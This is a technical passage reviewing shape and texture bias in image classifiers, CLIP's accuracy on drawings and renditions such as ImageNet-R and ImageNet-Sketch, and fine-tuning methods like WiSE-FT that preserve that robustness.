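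To avoid it, they made images that look more like photographs but contain contradictory evidence, such as a cat with elephant skin. These are called cue-conflict images. An algorithm for style transfer starts from one picture for the shape and another for the texture, and adjusts the pixels of a new image until a neural network responds to it in two required ways. Its responses must match those to the shape picture position by position. They must also match the texture picture's Gram matrix,

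$$G_{ij}=\sum_{k}F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of the network's filter *i* at position *k*. The matrix records how often two filters respond together, but the sum over positions discards where they do so. It therefore captures elephant skin without the elephant's outline.

The 160 objects and 48 texture pictures gave 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 broad categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. In 80 of them shape and texture belong to the same category, and later studies leave these out. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score, called shape bias, is

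$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks chose the texture more often than the shape, whereas people almost always chose the shape. However, shape bias alone does not seem to determine how well a network recognises drawings. AlexNet has the highest shape bias of the four but classifies only 12% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, while ResNet-50, a much better classifier in general, gets 22%.

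### Why photographs reward texture

Training on ImageNet's photographs does little to make a network learn whole outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can use only small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's photographs.

Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which an algorithm repaints every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The painted texture is unrelated to the class, so a network has to learn other features. On these images the same kind of BagNet fell to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on normal photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on photographs raised accuracy on photographs to 76.7%.

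Texture bias is not built into convolutional networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that these networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the training images make the two conflict. Changing the architecture or training objective had small effects on the bias, while data augmentation, which alters the training images, had a much larger one. Hermann et al. suggest that networks and people may differ mainly in the images they have seen, which fits the finding that renditions in CLIP's training data account for much of its accuracy on renditions.

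### Training a network to ignore small patches

If texture reliance causes the losses, training that discourages it should raise accuracy on renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch, tests this with a penalty on small patches. A side classifier tries to name the object from the network's early responses at each single location. The network trains to classify the whole picture while making the side classifier fail. It minimises

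$$\ell_{\text{whole}}-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i$$

where $\ell_{\text{whole}}$ is the loss of the main classifier, $\ell_i$ is the loss of the side classifier at location *i*, $n$ is the number of locations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The side classifier meanwhile trains to reduce its own loss.

Wang's group took a trained AlexNet and trained it with the penalty for five more passes through ImageNet's photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. The modified network recognised 1,617 drawings that AlexNet had missed, but it missed 1,098 that AlexNet had recognised, so much of what the penalty removed was evidently useful.

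The examples that improved include errors of local shape as well as texture. AlexNet had mistaken an Afghan hound for a mop, plausibly because their surfaces look similar. But it had also called a stethoscope a hook and a tricycle a safety pin, apparently because one curved part looked like the wrong object. The penalty cannot separate the two kinds of error, since a small patch can contain a curve, a texture or a colour.

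Colour may matter as much here as texture. Adding image changes borrowed from another method raised the score further, to 14.94%, a larger gain than the penalty had produced. The researchers describe one of these changes as turning parts of the training images grey, but they do not report how much that change contributed.

### Augmentation and ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues got larger gains from augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs altered by style transfer, AugMix or DeepAugment. As a simpler comparison, they also used speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random number near 1. The table also gives a rough estimate of effective robustness, calculated with the line through ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 from the section on measuring the loss.

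| Training images altered by | Error on ImageNet-R | Accuracy on photographs | Expected accuracy on ImageNet-R | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 63.9% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 0 |
| speckle noise | 62.1% | 91.9% | 35.2% | 37.9% | +2.7 |
| style transfer | 58.5% | 91.1% | 32.1% | 41.5% | +9.4 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 92.9% | 39.8% | 41.1% | +1.3 |
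| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 92.5% | 37.9% | 42.2% | +4.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 92.0% | 35.7% | 46.8% | +11.1 |

Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment lower the error by similar amounts, but only style transfer makes the network worse on photographs. Most of AugMix's gain is what one would expect from a slightly better network overall. Style transfer, which targets texture most directly, gives by far the largest effective robustness of any single method, and this is the best evidence for the texture hypothesis in these results.

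Hendrycks and colleagues also interpret their results as evidence that networks rely on texture. They contrast these results with tests that don't alter texture. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs of North American shop fronts misclassified 27.2% of similar photographs and 56.7% of photographs of French shop fronts. Style transfer and DeepAugment raised the error rate on the French photographs to 59.3% and 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%. If the augmentations made networks better at handling any change, they should have helped more on the French photographs.

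But style transfer also repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. The network may have improved because it stopped relying on textures such as fur and skin, or because it got used to brushstrokes. AugMix has a similar problem, since reducing the number of tones in a photograph makes it look a little like a cartoon. Even the best combination misclassifies more than half of ImageNet-R, compared with 11% for OpenAI's best CLIP model.

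### Shape bias in CLIP and in chat models

CLIP-style models have a stronger shape bias than ordinary ImageNet networks but a weaker one than people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

CLIP's shape bias is too low to explain its accuracy on renditions. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images has a shape bias of 81%, well above CLIP's. But none of the ResNet-50 networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, including the one trained with style transfer, classified more than 47% of ImageNet-R correctly, while CLIP's ViT-L/14 classified 88.9% correctly. A strong preference for shape evidently cannot replace what CLIP learned from its training images.

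Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied chat models, many of them built on CLIP-style image encoders. The researchers asked each model which of 16 options best described a cue-conflict image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% and averaged 61.6%. When asked for a short description instead, the models averaged 63.9%.

They conclude that chat models decide by shape more often than their image encoders do, but their paired comparisons are less clear. Of the 11 chat models they compared with their encoders, five had a higher shape bias than the encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, ranging from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 7.4.

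The wording of the question can change a model's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for the main shape or the main texture, and had a language model write new prompts and revise them based on the results. These prompts moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little change in accuracy. Steering towards texture usually worked better than steering towards shape. The image encoder must therefore pass on information about both, and the language model that answers the question can choose between them to a limited extent. A shape bias of 60% reflects how a model answers a particular question more than what its encoder can detect.

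*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of evidence and newer chat models. It includes images that combine the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time, while four recent models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the InternVL family did so between 42% and 60% of the time. Fine detail includes thin outlines as well as texture, so the test doesn't isolate texture, but it shows that these models use fine detail more than people do.

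Prompts had little effect on this choice. Asking for the coarse pattern raised its share by 7 to 15 points, while asking for the left or right half of a picture worked almost every time. The cues that resisted prompting were also hard to recover from the encoder's output. In another test, each image combined the strengths of one picture's spatial frequencies with another picture's phases, which determine where edges fall. Models and people both followed the phases at least 97% of the time, so the models also rely heavily on the layout of edges.

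### Units that respond to one concept in several forms

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI led by Gabriel Goh searched CLIP's image encoder for units (single numbers in the network's internal output) that respond to particular subjects. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, both in costume and in drawings.

A unit that responds to the written word "spider" as well as to pictures of spiders cannot depend on shape or texture alone, because the word has neither the shape nor the texture of a spider. The unit combines several kinds of evidence that appear with similar captions on the web. This gives CLIP a way to treat a photograph and a drawing alike without detecting a visual resemblance between them, as long as its training data includes both kinds of image. The unit's response to text also helps explain why a misleading word on a picture can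 change CLIP's answer. It remains unclear which part of a drawing activates the unit, and the red and blue of Spider-Man's costume might be enough.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A model can get a high score by recognising the shape in a few images and giving nonsense answers on the rest, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out.

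Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, when choosing among all 1,000 classes, named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. Restricting the choice to the test's categories raised these averages to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from the averages rose from 16% to 40%, although the networks and images were the same.

The cue-conflict images also favour texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) notes that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. Human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

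In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of background texture by removing the texture from everything except the object. The models' shape-bias scores rose even though the shapes had not changed, so some of the measured texture bias comes from the amount of texture in the picture.

People also find many of the images unclear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of them. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

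They built a replacement from 20 categories, ten that are easiest to recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten by texture, such as strawberry. Each image contains only one kind of evidence. For $N$ images, a model's sensitivity to that evidence is

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all classes. A correct first choice adds 1 to the sum and a correct fourth choice adds 0.25. The model's shape preference is its sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of its two sensitivities.

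On Kim and colleagues' test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP's models clearly preferred shape, though they had no consistent preference on the cue-conflict images. These encoders were tested with a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so the result does not directly describe zero-shot classification. The test also uses different objects for shape and texture. It can show that a network recognises an hourglass by its outline and a strawberry by its surface, but not which cue the network would use if a single object had both.

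### Whether shape bias predicts accuracy on renditions

The fairest test would compare networks that are equally accurate on ImageNet but differ in shape bias. The large studies of shape bias don't control for ImageNet accuracy, though some control for other factors.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, by different methods. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only moderately with average accuracy on three sets of renditions, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. Among adversarially trained networks, this average peaked at a shape bias of about 50%.

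Even the moderate correlation may be inflated, because some of the 48 networks had trained on Stylized-ImageNet. That training raises shape bias and also prepares a network for one of the three tests in the average.

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) reports the opposite relation on photographs for 624 ImageNet models that varied in both architecture and training. Models with more shape bias tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.45, so shape bias accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Kim and colleagues reproduced both patterns on the cue-conflict images. Accuracy increased with texture bias when only the training method varied, and with shape bias when only the architecture varied.

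Since the relation between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy can reverse, a simple correlation with accuracy on renditions is hard to interpret. A network may do better on drawings because it uses shape or because it is a better classifier. The measure of effective robustness offers a remedy, which is to add shape bias $s$ as a second predictor:

$$\mathrm{logit}(B)=w\,\mathrm{logit}(A)+c\,s+b$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on photographs, $B$ is accuracy on renditions, and $w$, $c$ and $b$ come from fitting the equation to many networks. If $c$ were close to zero, shape bias would add little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts. Gavrikov and Keuper publish the scores of all 48 networks, so anyone could fit this equation to each test set separately, but their paper does not include that analysis.

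The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which has the best ImageNet-R accuracy of the augmented networks in the table above, correctly classified some photographs that retained only the finest detail. Most of the other networks could not. Across all 48 networks, some ability to use fine detail was associated with better accuracy on renditions, which further complicates the texture hypothesis. Drawings consist largely of thin lines, which are also fine detail, so making a network ignore such detail could remove information it needs for sketches.

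### Weakening one kind of evidence at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one property of photographs at a time, rather than setting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To weaken texture, they smoothed the photographs with a filter that preserves strong edges. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local parts such as ears and wheels. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered photographs into 16 categories. The table gives each observer's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

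| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 97.7% |
| DeiT, a ViT with a different training recipe | 92.6% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

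The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test wrongly counted this as texture bias. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, so the architecture alone does not explain the weakness.

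The comparison between texture and shape is somewhat uneven because, by the researchers' measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would have hurt the networks more. The researchers also selected most of the photographs from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the pictures were unusually easy. The results show that these networks do not rely only on texture, but a ResNet-50 does rely on it to some extent, since it loses a fifth of its accuracy where people lose 2%.

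CLIP came closest to people on the first three tests. In greyscale, the convolutional EfficientNet kept slightly more of its accuracy (98.7%). But CLIP's advantage over label-trained Transformers on these tests is small. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, CLIP kept 2.3 points more of its accuracy than DeiT, a label-trained Transformer the same size as CLIP's image encoder. On ImageNet-R, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 beats a label-trained ViT-B/16 by 27 points. A general ability to cope with weaker texture seems unlikely to produce such a large lead, although the texture tests used 16 easy categories, which leave little room for differences to appear.

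### Missing colours and wrong colours

Most of these networks lose little accuracy when photographs are turned grey, but wrong colours reduce it much more. Wang's group trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered only the test images. Its accuracy was about 92% on normal images, 87.7% on grey ones and 62.8% on colour negatives. A negative also swaps light and dark, so colour may not account for the whole loss.

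Gare and colleagues tested CLIP's ResNet-50 on fruit and vegetables. They combined the names of 37 kinds with nine colours, collected web images for phrases such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand. CLIP classified 81.02% of the standard photographs correctly but only 51.25% of the colour variants. It tended to misclassify yellow aubergines as lemons. Prompts built from visual attributes raised accuracy on the colour variants by about 4 percentage points.

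Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the two sets contain different pictures. The colour variants include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured objects as well as photographs of rare varieties, so some of the fall must come from the change in style, as on ImageNet-R. The nine colours also include each fruit's normal colour, so some variants, such as a green apple, should be easy, and the loss on wrongly coloured fruit may be larger than the average. Recolouring the standard photographs with an image editor would have kept everything else constant.

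ImageNet-Sketch removes colour, as a grey photograph does, while many cartoons and toys in ImageNet-R have bright, unnatural colours that can mislead a network, which is closer to the fruit test. A network that uses colour could therefore lose more accuracy on pink plush elephants than on pencil drawings of elephants, even if it recognises the shape equally well in both.

### What the test sets can isolate

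The two sets also change texture differently. A drawing in ImageNet-Sketch replaces an animal's fur with blank paper or a few strokes, though some artists shade carefully enough to keep much of the texture. Many images in ImageNet-R have a different texture in place of the original. A plush dog has fabric where the fur should be, an embroidered one has thread, and a tattoo has human skin. These are natural cue-conflict images, in which the surface may suggest the wrong class.

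| Test | Intended change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | texture points to another class | background, some colour and pieces of outline |
| Smoothed photographs | weaker texture | some loss of shape |
| Colour variants of fruit | colour | the objects, the photographs and often the style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings in place of photographs | texture, colour, background and proportions together |
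| ImageNet-R | many media in place of photographs | the same properties, in a different mixture for each medium |

A low score on ImageNet-Sketch does not show whether missing texture, colour or background caused the errors. A high score is easier to interpret, because a network that recognises a plain outline drawing does not need natural texture. But it may have learned this from other drawings, as the experiments on training data suggest CLIP did.

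Researchers could use ImageNet-R to separate some causes of the drop if its images were labelled by medium as well as object. They could then compare toys, which keep a solid form but change the material, with paintings, which keep much of the colour and scene. Annotators would have to label 30,000 images by medium. The line drawings would need a separate group, since many of them come from ImageNet-Sketch.

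### An experiment that would separate the causes

The studies above each change several properties at once or use different objects in the two conditions. A cleaner experiment would alter the same photographs in every possible combination:

1. Take photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and have people trace the objects in them.
2. Make eight versions of each photograph, with natural or flattened texture, natural colour or grey, and the original background or blank paper.
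3. Have people draw the same object from the photograph, with the same pose and viewpoint.
4. Test two CLIP models that differ only in whether their training images included renditions, using the same prompts throughout.

The eight versions allow a separate estimate for each property. With $T$, $C$ and $D$ equal to 1 if the researcher has removed texture, colour or background, and 0 otherwise, the accuracy $p$ follows

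$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=b_0+b_T T+b_C C+b_D D+b_{TC}TC+b_{TD}TD+b_{CD}CD+b_{TCD}TCD$$

The coefficients $b_T$, $b_C$ and $b_D$ measure the drop from removing each property alone. The others measure whether removing several properties together causes a larger drop than the separate drops would suggest. This is likely for colour and texture, since an elephant may still be recognisable by its skin when colour is removed, or by its colour when texture is removed, but by neither when both are removed.

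If the drawings from step 3 are much harder to classify than photographs with the texture, colour and background removed, the additional loss of accuracy must come from drawn lines and altered proportions. The Sketchy database already has people's drawings of particular photographs for 125 classes, so this comparison does not need new drawings.

If the texture hypothesis is right, flattening the texture alone should lower the accuracy of the model trained without renditions nearly as much as the drawing does. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, that model should do fairly well on the flattened photographs and fail mainly on the drawings, while the model trained with renditions should do well on both. Geirhos and colleagues' objection about silhouettes still applies, because a flattened photograph is also an unfamiliar kind of image. A control edit, such as a thin grid over an otherwise intact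 photograph, would roughly show how much accuracy a model loses from unfamiliarity alone.

A separate training experiment could show what style transfer contributes. One ResNet-50 would train on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of artworks, and another on the same photographs with random natural textures, such as bark, sand or cloth. Neither network could rely on the objects' own surfaces, but only the first would see images that look like paintings. If both gained equally on ImageNet-R, the gain would come from less reliance on texture. If the network trained on artworks gained much more, most of its advantage would come from familiarity with art.

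## What adapting the model to photographs costs

Training a CLIP-style model further on ImageNet's labelled photographs makes it more accurate on ImageNet but usually less accurate on renditions. Training all the weights of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 this way raises its ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30% and lowers its ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.60% to 65.60%. Simple changes to the procedure recover most of the loss. The best known, from 2021, averages the weights of the original and retrained models, and later methods have hardly improved on it.

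### A new classifier on the same features

In 2021, CLIP's developers tried the mildest form of adaptation, a linear probe, which trains only a linear classifier on the image encoder's output. They left the encoder unchanged and replaced the class vectors from the text encoder with new ones fitted to ImageNet's labelled photographs.

The probe raised the best CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, a gain the developers compared to about three years of progress on that benchmark. Accuracy also rose by almost 6 points on ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection procedure. The probe did worse than the zero-shot classifier on renditions, by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. It also did worse on two sets of photographs, by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. The gain was therefore confined to photographs collected in ImageNet's way.

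The encoder produced exactly the same features as before, so the new class vectors must have caused the losses. A vector made from the text "a photo of a dog" reflects captions of many kinds of pictures. A vector fitted to ImageNet can give extra weight to features that help classify its photographs, such as fur or grass, and the training set has no drawings on which that weighting would cause errors.

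The developers then trained classifiers on 1 to 128 labelled photographs per class. All these classifiers had more effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) than earlier ImageNet models, but this advantage shrank as the number of photographs grew and was mostly gone with the full training set. The zero-shot classifier was clearly more robust than a few-example classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, so higher accuracy on photographs doesn't fully explain the decline.

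### Training the whole model

Full fine-tuning also changes the image encoder's weights. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues compared it with a linear probe on the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels.

| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 89.0% | 60.9% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 85.3% | 58.7% |
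| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 79.8% | 57.9% |

Full fine-tuning gained one more point on ImageNet than the probe and lost another 5.5 on ImageNet-R.

Smaller models can lose more. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026), the source of the ViT-B/16 figures at the start of this section, also reports a fall on ImageNet-Sketch from 48.30% to 45.10%. Chen and colleagues give 46.3% for the fine-tuned model, so the loss on sketches is about 2 to 3 points. The drop from photographs to sketches grew from 20.1 to 36.2 points, but 13 of those 16 extra points come from the improvement on photographs. Fine-tuning removes much of CLIP's advantage, but the tuned model still does better than a ViT-B/16 trained only on labelled images, which scores 50.9% on ImageNet-R and 38.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

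Accuracy suffers more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch in all these comparisons. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, Chopra and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 41.44% to 43.34% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 68.83% to 60.85%. A likely reason is that ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000 classes. Training on labels teaches a model to separate similar classes, which also helps it classify sketches and offsets part of the damage. ImageNet-R has only 200 fairly distinct classes, so accuracy there benefits less.

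The size of the loss also depends on training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 for ten passes through the data at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points on the shifted sets, so someone choosing settings by ImageNet accuracy would not notice the larger difference.

### Two explanations

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proposes that fine-tuning damages good features when it starts with a bad last layer. Training corrects the errors by changing the last layer and the features together, but it mostly changes the features of images like those in the training set.

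An invented network with a single feature shows the mechanism. The encoder gives a photograph the feature value $b_p$ and a drawing the value $b_d$, and the last layer multiplies the feature by $v$. Pretraining has set $b_p=b_d=1$, and the correct output is 1 for both pictures, so $v=1$ would be perfect. Training on photographs alone reduces the error $\frac{1}{2}(vb_p-1)^2$, and in small steps the three numbers change at the rates

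$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-(vb_p-1)\,b_p,\qquad \frac{db_p}{dt}=-(vb_p-1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_d}{dt}=0$$

Suppose $v$ starts at 0.5. Training stops when $vb_p=1$. Since $v^2-b_p^2$ stays constant, this happens at $v\approx0.83$ and $b_p\approx1.20$. The photograph now gets the correct output, but the drawing gets 0.83, because its feature stayed at 1 while the last layer adjusted to the changed feature for photographs. If $v$ had first been set to 1, there would have been no error to correct, and neither feature would have changed.

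Measurements in the same paper fit this account. Fine-tuning changed the features of images similar to the training data more than those of shifted images. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller. When the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, fine-tuning did not match a linear probe on the shifted data at any point in training. It did better than the probe when the pretrained features were poorer or the test images were close to the training images.

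This can't be the whole explanation for CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from the zero-shot class vectors rather than a bad last layer, and the model still lost 9.2 points on ImageNet-R.

The other explanation is that training on photographs rewards features that only photographs have. The linear probe supports this, because its accuracy on renditions fell even though the encoder didn't change. With ViT-L/14, the probe lost 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, while full fine-tuning lost 9.2 and 3.0. If the probe's loss is a fair measure of this effect, reliance on photographic features explains about 40% of the fine-tuning loss on ImageNet-R and most of it on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's developers raised the same possibility in 2021 but said they had no confident answer.

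Chopra and colleagues emphasise how far the weights move. For a ViT-B/32, they measured the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the tuned weights $\theta$ as a share of the original's size, $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\lVert\theta_0\rVert$. Across the methods they compared, a larger distance went with lower accuracy on eight unrelated classification tests, with a correlation of −0.82. But several of those methods train on adversarial images, which itself lowers accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.38 and lost 2.1 points on the eight tests, while one adversarial method moved them by 0.13 and lost 14.1. Distance alone is therefore at best a rough guide to how much accuracy a tuned model loses on other tasks.

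### Averaging the original and tuned weights

The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, which turns the original weights $\theta_0$ into new weights $\theta_1$. The second takes a weighted average of every weight in the two models:

$$\theta_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\,\theta_0+\gamma\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient $\gamma$ runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the tuned one), and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the test images. The result is a single model the same size as the original, so it takes no longer to run.

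When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Suppose that for a picture of a plush dog, the zero-shot classifier scores "dog" 3 points above "cat", and the tuned one scores "cat" 1 point above "dog". With $\gamma=0.5$, "dog" wins by 1 point. The average helps because each classifier tends to have larger margins on the images it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found that the tuned classifier had larger margins on ImageNet, while the zero-shot classifier had larger margins on the shifted sets. When the two disagreed, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

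It is more surprising that averaging works for a whole network. If two networks start from different random values, their average usually does no better than chance. Here the tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\gamma)\ge(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

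The right side is the accuracy of sending a random share $\gamma$ of the images to the tuned model and the rest to the original. For some values of $\gamma$, the averaged model was more accurate than either the tuned model or the original.

With $\gamma=0.5$, the averaged ViT-L/14 scored 86.8% on ImageNet, 89.4% on ImageNet-R and 64.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, beating both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on all three. For BASIC, Google's larger model of the same kind, the averaged model was over 7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one on the shifted sets and 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet.

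Results for smaller models are less impressive. Chopra and colleagues report 82.50%, 75.10% and 51.60% on the same three tests for a ViT-B/16. This beats both the original and the tuned model on photographs and sketches, but is 2.5 points below the original on ImageNet-R. Their averaged ViT-B/32 scored 70.20% on ImageNet and 63.78% on ImageNet-R. Sending a random 60% of the images to the tuned ViT-B/32 and the rest to the original would have scored slightly higher, at about 70.3% and 64.0%. The inequality above therefore narrowly fails for this model, so it is an observation about particular models and training runs, not a guarantee.

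### Other ways to limit the loss

LP-FT is a remedy based on the distortion explanation. It fits the last layer while the encoder stays fixed, then trains all the weights, with the last layer initialized to its fitted weights. The first step adds little computation.

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's task of matching images to text with ordinary classification. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (FLYP) instead turns each label into a caption and continues with the contrastive loss from pretraining, so the loss still uses the text encoder. According to the paper, why this works better is an open question.

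Other methods, including L2-SP, TPGM and SPD, keep the weights near their original values. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the training loss.

Chen and colleagues proposed RAda in 2025. A CLIP score is a sum of products, one for each of the numbers in the shared vector. RAda multiplies each product by a learned factor $M_{k,j}$, so that the score of class *k* becomes

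$$\sum_j M_{k,j}\,u_j\,w_{k,j}$$

where $u_j$ and $w_{k,j}$ are the *j*-th numbers in the image vector and the class vector. A small attention layer computes the factors for each picture. They all start at 1, which leaves CLIP's predictions unchanged. In the version called RAda-FT, this layer trains first and the whole model afterwards, in the same order as LP-FT.

GRACE, a method by Chopra and colleagues, restricts the changes to a small part of the weight space and adds a form of adversarial training.

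The table brings together results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from the papers by Chen and colleagues and Chopra and colleagues.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.35% | 77.60% | 48.30% |
| Linear probe | 79.9% | 70.8% | 46.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.30% | 65.60% | 45.10% |
| L2-SP | 81.7% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| LP-FT | 81.7% | 73.5% | 50.3% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 71.4% | 49.6% |
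| TPGM | 82.85% | 72.80% | 50.20% |
| SPD | 82.40% | 72.10% | 49.80% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.50% | 75.10% | 51.60% |
| RAda-FT (2025) | 81.4% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| GRACE (2026) | 82.30% | 67.80% | 49.30% |

All eight remedies, from L2-SP down, beat the zero-shot model on sketches as well as photographs, so fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce accuracy on drawings. None of them matches the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R. RAda-FT comes closest, 0.4 points ahead of WiSE-FT, but it trails WiSE-FT by 1.2 points on sketches and 1.1 on ImageNet. WiSE-FT still has the best overall balance in the table, five years after its release. GRACE does much worse on ImageNet-R, but it is designed to resist adversarial attacks. When an attacker alters ImageNet's photographs to cause errors, GRACE still classifies 32.4% correctly, while WiSE-FT, FLYP, TPGM and SPD get none right.

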